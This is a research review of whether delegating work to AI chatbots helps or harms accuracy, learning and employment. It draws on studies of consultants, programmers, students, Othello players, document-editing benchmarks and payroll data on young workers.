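| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

AI made the consultants faster and their answers more coherent, but it also made the answers wrong more often. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have preferred those from the less accurate groups.

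These comparisons concern access to AI. For the brand task, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, also describe how 244 consultants used GPT-4. They are probably the same people as in the table's two AI groups, which had 125 and 119 members. The researchers sorted them into three modes:

- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with GPT-4 throughout, dividing up the problem, questioning its answers and asking for changes.
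- "Centaurs" (14%) did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for specific help. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over nearly the whole task, often in one or two prompts. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of them didn't change the output at all.

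Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Self-automators, who delegated, did worse on both measures than centaurs, the most clearly augmentative group. Cyborgs' more active approach didn't always protect them from mistakes. Some asked GPT-4 to check its own work and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong answer.

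However, the consultants chose their own modes. Someone who had already noticed the important details in the interviews had less reason to hand over the analysis, so understanding the problem could have led people to work as centaurs, rather than the other way round. Only about 34 consultants were centaurs. They were the most accurate of the three groups, but not necessarily more accurate than consultants without AI, who were right 84.5% of the time. A newer model might also solve the brand task from a single prompt, and then self-automators would get it right too.

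In a field experiment at a technology consulting firm, researchers randomly gave some of the 250 participants ChatGPT for a working week. Tulane University reports that those with access came up with more novel and practical ideas. The people who gained most planned their approach and adjusted it as they went. But this experiment has the same limitation, because the researchers assigned only access to ChatGPT, and the people who gained most may differ from the others in further ways.

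### A newer study with an AI agent

Ma and colleagues graded their 20 participants' analyses for completeness and validity. All the participants used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The nine who began by pasting in the task averaged 82% for completeness and 51% for validity. The five who began by exploring the data and dividing up the problem averaged 18% for completeness and 65% for validity.

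The difference in completeness is large, and delegation clearly helped people finish within 30 minutes. The evidence on validity is much weaker. The researchers say in their summary that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. But the validity gap they tested was between participants who understood their work well (62%) and those who didn't (51%), and it wasn't statistically significant.

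The scoring may also favour unfinished work. The graders skipped validity questions that didn't apply, so a participant who never trained a model couldn't lose points for the error with invented labels that most of the others made. Some of the apparent advantage of working more slowly could come from not reaching the training step.

Asking the AI to check its work didn't solve this problem. Two participants who did so submitted complete analyses, but neither noticed the error. One had asked whether the prototype met all the requirements, which is a question about completeness.

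### When should delegation win?

A simple comparison of costs explains much of this pattern. Considering only the work at hand, delegating pays if:

time to specify and check + (chatbot's chance of an undetected error × cost of the error) < time to do it oneself + (one's own chance of an undetected error × cost of the error)

Suppose Ruth needs an hour to make her budget by hand, or ten minutes to ask a chatbot for one and check it. The chatbot's budget has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that she misses, compared with 5% for her own. Delegating saves 50 minutes but adds five percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile unless a mistake would take her more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, to fix. With the same error rates, she could reasonably delegate a household budget but not a tax return, if a mistake on the return could take weeks to fix.

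Delegation has the clearest advantage when the model is better than the user. In the game puzzles that Li and colleagues studied, the chatbot named the best move far more often when players asked it for a move than when they asked about a move of their own. The consultants who had done worst on an earlier test without AI gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe task. But people need to recognise when the model is better. Yao cites a 2022 study by Fügener and colleagues that found people delegate poorly because they misjudge their own knowledge.

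The task should also be easy to specify. A request to convert a file is hard to misunderstand, but a designer may need many attempts to describe the poster they want. Delegating saves no time if writing the instructions takes as long as doing the work.

Errors also need to be easy to spot. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a consultant would have to go back to the interviews and redo much of the analysis to find out that a brand recommendation is wrong. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh quotes one of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, who says automation seems acceptable for repetitive, menial work with little risk but warns against using it for a strategic recommendation to a chief executive.

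### Twenty edits without checking

Errors can build up when someone delegates a series of changes to the same document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) simulates this in DELEGATE-52, which uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Every edit in the simulation has a reverse. For example, the model first splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A model that makes no mistakes will end up with the original document. The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 interactions, and calculated:

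score after k interactions = similarity between the original and the document after k ÷ 2 round trips

A separate program for each field compares the contents. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't. The table gives scores out of 100 for the three strongest of the 19 models and for the older GPT-4o. The last column is the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

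| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three strongest models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the only field in which most of the models met it.

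Large, occasional failures caused about 80% of the damage, so a good first result is weak evidence that later ones will be good. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. The stronger models' errors were mostly altered rather than missing content, and alterations are probably harder to notice. Users may also not check carefully, since Anthropic found that they questioned Claude's reasoning less when it produced a document or another artifact.

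Final scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving four models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of six points, though the researchers used a basic set-up and expect better ones are possible.

DELEGATE-52 estimates the risk of delegating without checking, since nobody in the simulation reads the document between edits, though a careful user might. It also doesn't include people making the same 20 edits by hand, so it can't show that delegated documents are worse than the ones people would have produced themselves.

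The scores also go out of date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The 25% figure describes the best models of early 2026 and probably overstates the errors of later models.

### When a chat goes wrong

Users can fix some delegated work if they notice a problem. Shao and colleagues had a model look through a sample of Claude.ai conversations for "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. It found friction in 49.7% of them. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, an unclear request led Claude to misinterpret what the user wanted, and in another 18.8% the unclear request was the main cause of the friction. Unclear requests therefore played a part in about six in ten conversations with friction, which supports the idea that delegation works best when a task is easy to specify.

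The model also judged whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning. Some responses had better results than others:

| User's response | Conversations with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asked clarifying questions or otherwise checked for a misunderstanding | 67.1% |
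| Repaired a misunderstanding, for example by correcting it or supplying missing material | 61.8% |

Simply rewording the request was less successful, with an unproductive outcome in 19.8% of cases.

These figures are correlations, so they don't show that more users should challenge Claude. People who can challenge its reasoning probably know more about the subject and may have been more likely to get a good result anyway. Users' responses also depend on the problem they face. Pasting in a file that Claude couldn't open solves a different problem from pointing out a flaw in an argument.

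A conversation can be rated productive even if its result is wrong. If a cyborg consultant had questioned GPT-4's recommendation and accepted a clear but mistaken explanation, a model reading the transcript might well have called the exchange productive. The figures also leave out errors that users never noticed. If Ruth's budget had contained a mistake, the conversation would probably still have counted as free of friction because she replied "Perfect, thanks."

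## Are people who delegate less able to work without the chatbot afterwards?

A finished budget doesn't show whether Ruth could make the next one herself. To find out, researchers have to test people afterwards without the chatbot. In most studies that do this, people who had asked the chatbot for answers scored lower than people who had asked for hints or explanations. It is less certain that asking for answers caused the lower scores, because people in these studies always chose for themselves what to ask and how hard to think about the reply, even if researchers randomly assigned which chatbot they got or whether they got one.

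### Answers or hints

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students in math classes at a Turkish high school. Students solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, and some also had a chatbot. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

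Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than students with only a textbook, but 17% lower in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the GPT Base students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, scored 127% higher in practice. They showed no detectable loss in the exam, but did only about as well in it as the textbook group.

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. Some of the loss could therefore come from learning wrong methods.

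Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which randomly chosen learners were steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves while using the same AI tool as the other learners. The table gives the differences in later test scores in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average student past about 8% of the others.

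| How researchers steered learners | Difference in later test scores |
|---|---|
| A tutor that withheld answers (Bastani and colleagues) | +0.18 SD |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 SD |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| A tutor that guided learners through the work | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Written guidance that reduced the pasting of questions | No gain |

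Selection can't easily explain the four gains, because learners didn't choose their own group. However, the researchers randomised how learners were steered, not how much thinking they did. A learner can ignore advice or click through hints, and someone who takes notes may also spend longer on the task.

More recent evidence shows that AI can improve unaided performance when instructors decide how students use it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the tools raised exam scores by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students had little chance to use AI. The trial measured the effect of the tools as a whole, and it doesn't show how much of the work students did themselves when using them.

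Leaving more of the work to the learner doesn't always help. Fan reviews a trial with 329 students in which those given direct feedback had about three times higher odds of revising an assignment than those given questions that only prompted reflection. Beginners often didn't know how to act on the questions. The trial measured revision, not later ability, but it suggests that a chatbot can give too little help as well as too much.

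### The programmers' quiz

Other experiments randomise access to AI and let people use it as they like. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

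Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports in its summary that programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%. The paper calls this a 17% reduction, but it is a difference of 17 percentage points. Measured the same way as the 17% loss in the Turkish exams, it would be a reduction of 25%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which would be 15 percentage points.)

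Programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
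|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Only asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then delegated all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
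| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by the number of people, the three lowest-scoring patterns average 33% and the other three average 69%, which is about the same as programmers without AI. The people who scored 86% also let the assistant write their code, and differed from the delegators mainly in asking about the code afterwards. This supports Yao's point that a person can delegate a task and still learn from the result, though the evidence comes from only two people.

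Iterative debugging was the slowest pattern and had the lowest scores. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to count feedback loops as automation, since these programmers sent many messages but left the diagnosis to the assistant. But confusion about the library could also explain the low scores, because a confused programmer will make more errors, ask for more help and do badly on the quiz, even if asking for help did no harm.

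### Losing the assistant without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone.

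| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but those with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The final analysis left out 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. When the researchers used a pretest without AI instead, the gap shrank to six points.

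The researchers gave the assistant the correct solution to every problem, so wrong answers can't explain the loss here, though they might with GPT Base. Lower motivation could explain part of it. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and in two of the three experiments people who had lost the assistant skipped significantly more problems. Some may have been able to solve the fraction problems but unwilling to work by hand after getting answers with one click. The final problems came immediately after the practice, so the results don't show whether the loss would last until the next day.

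In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI users how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly used it to get answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI (77%). The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, which fits the idea that asking for answers made people less able to solve problems alone.

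However, 12% of people with access to the assistant said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems alone. An unused assistant is unlikely to have taught them anything, so they were probably better or more motivated from the start, and a pretest of three easy problems didn't detect the difference. The group without AI must include a similar share of people who would have ignored the assistant. If those people also solved 89%, the rest of that group averaged about 75%. The loss for people who asked for answers is then about 10 points instead of 12, assuming that hints did no harm.

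### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken straight afterwards without it. A week later, they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though that estimate was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

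Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, though nobody broke the rules a week later. Excluding the rule-breakers lowers the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on whether they were identified from students' own reports, proctors' observations or both.

The Middlebury students also had more reason to learn than participants in the other experiments. They knew that a test was coming, and each correct answer earned them a lottery ticket. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same however many questions they got right. The students used nearly all of their 35 minutes with or without AI, but those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Delegating part of an assignment may therefore help people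 learn if they spend the time saved on the subject, but no experiment here varied the incentives to test this.

A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT logs and labelled 61% of the AI users as augmentation, 9% as automation and 27% as mixed. The table compares each group with students who had no AI.

| Use of AI | Test, same day | Essay written with AI | Test, a week later | Essay without AI, a week later |
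|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.34 SD | +0.09 SD | +0.24 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Mixed | +0.58 SD | +0.89 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Automation | +0.29 SD | +1.50 SD | −0.24 SD | −0.14 SD |

The automation group submitted by far the best essays, but a week later they wrote slightly worse essays than students who never had AI. The drop in their essay scores is statistically significant, though their low score on the later test could easily be due to chance. If about half of the 211 students had access to AI, and about 70% of those used it, the automation group had only six or seven people.

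The mixed group, who had ChatGPT both explain things and write some of the text, did at least as well as the augmentation group on every measure. Delegating part of the essay didn't seem to hurt their results.

### Othello with and without a coach

Li and colleagues, who coded the dialogue acts described earlier, give the most detailed account of how people's messages relate to their later performance without AI. In their Othello study, 111 people had help from a GPT-5.5 coach while finishing a game against a computer, then finished two similar games alone. Another 100 people played all three games without AI. A player's score is the number of their discs on the 64-square board at the end, so 33 is enough to win. The researchers gave the coach the best move each turn and let it reveal that move on request.

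| Share of a player's messages containing | Correlation with score, with the coach | Correlation with score, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Solution requests | +0.375 | −0.22 |
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |

Players who often asked the coach for the move did better with it, as expected when the coach knows the best move, but somewhat worse alone. Thinking aloud was almost unrelated to scores in the coached game but moderately related to later scores. In the smaller Connect Four study, people who thought aloud more also did better alone.

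Players who did better with the coach tended to do worse in the later games (a correlation of −0.31). Of the 29 players who won with the coach, 11 (38%) reached the median score when they played alone, compared with 45 of the 68 (66%) who hadn't won. One player, who wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won the coached game with 33 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares usually beat middle ones, and lost the coached game badly with 19 discs. That player then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study, but still described the coach as "not helpful".

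On average, using the coach did no detectable harm to players' later play. Players with the coach finished the first game with 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without AI. In the later games they were 0.25 discs ahead, with a confidence interval from 0.6 behind to 1.1 ahead. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages scored 1.8 discs more than people who never had AI. No group, including the players who asked for the most moves, scored reliably less. Delegators in this study seem to have missed a chance to learn rather than lost an ability. However, players with the coach had to send at least five messages, which may have biased the comparison by favouring persistent people.

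Players who had used the coach also felt more successful in the later games than people without AI did, although their scores were almost the same. People may therefore be poor judges of what they have learned from a chatbot.

#### What the rewritten messages show

In the replays described earlier, Li and colleagues changed only the wording of players' messages, so the differences in the replies came from the wording. Open requests drew more direct answers, and questions about the previous move drew more descriptions of the board. Both effects appeared with four models.

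But nobody read the new replies or played another game after them, so the replays can't show that people learn more if they word their questions differently. The study has only correlations on that question. Players who received more descriptions of the board did better alone (+0.23), and players who received more direct answers did worse (−0.24). Asking for approval of a named square didn't predict how players did later, even though players who did so were very likely to be told the best move. Most players sent few such messages, so a real effect would have been hard to find.

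Li and colleagues also checked whether better players thought aloud more. Before the coach appeared, they had recorded each player's first move, confidence in that move and opinion of their own skill. Adjusting for these hardly changed the result for thinking aloud. However, the three measures barely predicted the scores of people who played without AI, so they are weak evidence about skill. The researchers accept that thinking aloud may be a sign of close attention to the board, which would help a player with or without a coach.

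### Evidence from years of practice

Hour-long experiments can't show the effects of years of delegation. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see whether they used AI, so the study looked for a pattern that AI help would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after an error.

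Most of these users never appeared on the entry lists of two elite contests that ban AI. Among them, users whose pattern was one SD stronger after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer points in their Codeforces rating, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who appeared on the lists, the relationship was smaller and not statistically significant. Among those who reached one of the contests and had started practising in the AI era, a larger shift towards the pattern before the contest was associated with higher team scores (p = 0.055).

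Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, remove people who let AI replace their practice and admit people who use it to practise better. That is plausible, but the measure is indirect, and people who are becoming more skilled also solve more problems at the first attempt. The shift towards the pattern also didn't clearly coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests don't prevent AI use, so ratings may overstate what heavy AI users can do alone.

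*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a mathematics learning platform to compare problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention of the AI-solvable material fell in supervised tests. In unsupervised tests it appeared to improve, and the odds of a correct answer rose by 85% in total. A general decline in students' ability would have lowered scores in both kinds of test, so students most likely used AI in the unsupervised tests and learned less. But the platform doesn't record who used AI, so the study can't compare students who delegated with students who asked for explanations.

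The effect may also depend on how much people already know. Yao describes a three-month experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their results were more often either very good or very poor, which might mean that some of them learned from using AI while others had it do the work.

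Experience doesn't always protect people, though. Yao also cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI to help spot these growths, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This suggests that people can lose a skill they already have as well as fail to learn a new one, although the study was observational and the AI wasn't a chatbot.

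### Did delegating cause the difference?

Differences in ability could produce these results even if delegation did no harm. Suppose half of a class would score 75% on a test and half would score 55%, whatever they asked a chatbot. If 80% of the weaker students and 20% of the stronger ones ask for answers, those who ask for answers will average 59% and the rest 71%. That 12-point gap is about as large as the one Liu and colleagues found between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

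One of the six steering experiments gives the clearest reason to suspect selection, meaning that the students who pasted most may have been the ones who would have struggled anyway. Contractor and Reyes report that heavy copy-pasters in that trial scored below the average of students without AI, as we would expect if pasting were harmful. But when the researchers gave some students guidance that reduced pasting, exam scores didn't rise. It's also possible that the guidance changed pasting too little, or led students to retype their questions without thinking any harder.

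The main evidence for a causal effect comes from the other steering experiments and from the losses among people randomly assigned to receive AI. Delegation could also obviously cause harm by reducing how much people practice. Asking for answers therefore probably reduces what beginners learn, at least when they have no other reason to study the material. The size of the effect is far less certain, and the gaps between people who chose different modes probably overstate how much one person would gain by changing how they ask.

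None of this evidence applies directly to someone like Ruth, who may only have wanted a budget. Nearly all the experiments tested people on something they were trying to learn or had just practised.

### Linking transcripts to later tests

Fan argues that companies with millions of transcripts don't know what users can do without AI, while researchers who test people have small samples. No study Fan reviewed had, on a meaningful scale, linked a person's use of a general chatbot to that person's later unaided performance. Codeforces and the mathematics platform have both kinds of record only because tests are part of the service. The obstacle isn't mainly technical, since designers of tutoring software have linked students' messages to their learning for years.

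The quantity of interest is simple:

change in unaided ability = unaided score after a period of use − unaided score before it

Fan proposes asking users for consent to link their chatbot records to independent tests, and randomly varying whether the chatbot gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt. The tests should come after a delay and include new problems, because someone can remember an answer for ten minutes without being able to use the idea elsewhere. The results from the mathematics platform show that supervision is necessary too. Researchers would also have to check that their labels reflect who did the thinking.

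To study the user's own behaviour, researchers could randomly encourage it. For example, half of the users might see a request to write down their own plan before the chatbot replies. If the request changes later scores only by changing how people ask, then:

effect of the behaviour = effect of the request on scores ÷ effect of the request on the behaviour

Suppose the request raises the share of people who state a plan from 30% to 50%, and raises the average test score by 2 points. The estimated effect is 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points for the people who stated a plan because of the request. Contractor and Reyes used the same method to estimate the effect of actual use from the effect of access, which raised their estimate of the immediate gain from 0.28 SD to 0.41 SD. The 10-point estimate would be too high if the request also helped in some other way, for instance by making people slow down and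 read the question properly.

Such a study would need many more people than most of the experiments so far. Suppose researchers only want to compare people who delegate everything with people who use AI to support their own work, and the true difference in later scores is 0.2 SD. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, the group sizes have to satisfy:

1 ÷ (number who delegate) + 1 ÷ (number who don't) = (0.2 ÷ 2.8)² = 0.0051

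If the proportions were the same as at Middlebury, where 9% of AI users delegated and 61% didn't, the study would need about 2,500 AI users, including 225 who delegate and 1,525 who don't. Testing people beforehand would reduce the number needed, because researchers could account for what people already knew. But more people would have to join at the start, since some would not return for the later test. If those who had come to depend on the chatbot were the least willing to take a test without it, the study would underestimate the harm.

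## What do measures of delegation say about jobs and pay?

Economists connect chatbot transcripts to payroll records through O*NET, the US database of occupations, which divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They need this link because transcripts rarely reveal the user's occupation, and payroll records don't include chatbot use.

### From conversations to occupations

Anthropic's classifiers match each conversation to an O*NET task and also assign it a collaboration mode. For every task with enough conversations, Anthropic can then publish the share that were automation, augmentation or neither. Researchers combine these shares into a figure for each occupation. Here is an invented example for bookkeepers:

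| Task | Matching conversations | Automation share | Share of a bookkeeper's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering transactions | 600 | 60% | 10% |
| Finding errors in accounts | 300 | 30% | 60% |
| Explaining figures to clients | 100 | 20% | 30% |

automation share for the occupation = (600 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000 = 47%

This calculation gives most weight to the task that people most often bring to Claude. If we weight the tasks by bookkeepers' time instead, the share is only 30%.

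The people in these conversations may not be bookkeepers, either. Ruth's household budget could easily count towards a bookkeeping task. In the survey of Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. General maintenance and repair workers are one example of the most augmentative occupations in Anthropic's March 2025 data, but someone who asks Claude about a dripping tap is more likely to be fixing one at home than to repair taps for a living.

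The mapping also treats each task separately, although people often hand over several together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who has AI fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and checks only the report. They call the first two steps automated, because nobody reviews them, and the report augmented. In their model, the expected time for such a chain is:

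expected time = time to manage and check the last step ÷ chance that every step succeeds

A task that is faster to do by hand can still be worth delegating if the next task is delegated too. Suppose a data scientist has to do an analysis and then draft a report. The analysis takes 20 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 25 minutes to manage and check and succeeds 90% of the time, so the expected time, including retries, is about 28 minutes. Drafting the report with AI takes 30 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected 37.5 minutes. Doing the analysis by hand and the report with AI therefore takes an expected 57.5 minutes. Delegating both and checking only the report takes an expected 30 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8), or about 42 minutes.

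Demirer and colleagues found some sign of this in Anthropic's data. After accounting for the type of occupation or activity, they estimated that people were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. They used a language model to put the tasks in order because O*NET doesn't record the order. They also merged automation and augmentation into one category because Anthropic's labels don't reflect where a task falls in the workflow.

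### Employment of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study to keep the two categories apart. The August 2026 revision, which updates a version first published in August 2025, uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, a rating of how much language models could help with an occupation's tasks.

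Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure comes from comparing the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The employment shortfall among young workers in the most exposed occupations was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of it reflects growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that the same share of jobs disappeared. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Base pay has changed little, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

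None of these figures uses the delegation labels. To include them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues related each occupation's change in employment to its automation share, augmentation share and overall Claude use together. The table shows the change in employment associated with a share one standard deviation higher. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 data | Augmentation, March 2025 data | Automation, later data | Augmentation, later data |
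|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8%* | +1.6% | −8.4%* | −1.0% |
| 26–30 | −3.6%* | +1.0% | −4.1%* | −0.2% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% | −1.8% | −0.1% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% | −1.8%* | −1.2% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4%* | −0.8% | +2.4%* |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% | −0.4% | +1.4%* |

Employment of the youngest workers fell most where people use Claude for automation. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, calls the distinction between automation and augmentation the key variable, according to Fortune (2026). The result for young workers is similar in the later data, which also include business use through the API, so it doesn't depend on one set of labels. Augmentation is associated with modest gains for workers over 40, but the estimates for people in their twenties are close to zero.

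The timing makes this result hard to interpret. The employment changes start in November 2022, but Anthropic's earliest labels describe conversations from December 2024. Employers may have hired fewer juniors because AI could do their tasks, or they may have cut hiring for another reason, after which the remaining staff handed the juniors' work to Claude. Accountants and receptionists are among the occupations with high automation shares, and their entry-level work could also be vulnerable to ordinary software or outsourcing.

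### Criticisms and replies

Most criticism of the study concerns the 19% gap. Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested that rising interest rates might explain it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. In the August revision, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the gap between the most and least exposed groups (17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9). However, they acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

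Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed by then. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom and were over by November 2022, while the other 17 came later. The later fall is therefore unlikely to be a simple return to normal, but this doesn't show that AI caused it.

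Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work, which may make companies less willing to take on beginners, explains much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis on the ADP data with both factors included, the association with AI grew stronger and the one with remote work mostly disappeared. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and neither analysis is conclusive.

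Adjusting for education has a larger effect, halving the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. If schools and universities taught less during the pandemic, employers might have hired fewer graduates even without AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as a range.

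The gap may also be smaller at firms that aren't ADP customers. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. In comparisons within firms that use the 2025 version's filters, the estimated fall for the most exposed group has also shrunk, from about 11% to 5%, and is no longer statistically significant.

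Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates, education and remote work wouldn't predict a decline concentrated in occupations with automative use. The argument is reasonable, but the regression behind the table above doesn't adjust for any of the three. Education is the most important omission, because adjusting for it weakens the main result so much.

### What heavy delegators expect

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their sessions. Those who delegated heavily to Claude were more hopeful about their own jobs than those who didn't.

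Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, both now and in a year. Nearly six in ten expected the share to rise, and over a third thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

Heavy delegators were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on their pay, job security and ability to find a new job, even though they gave higher estimates for both dates. They were also more optimistic about meaning, autonomy and human contact at work. The differences were largest for pay and finding a new job.

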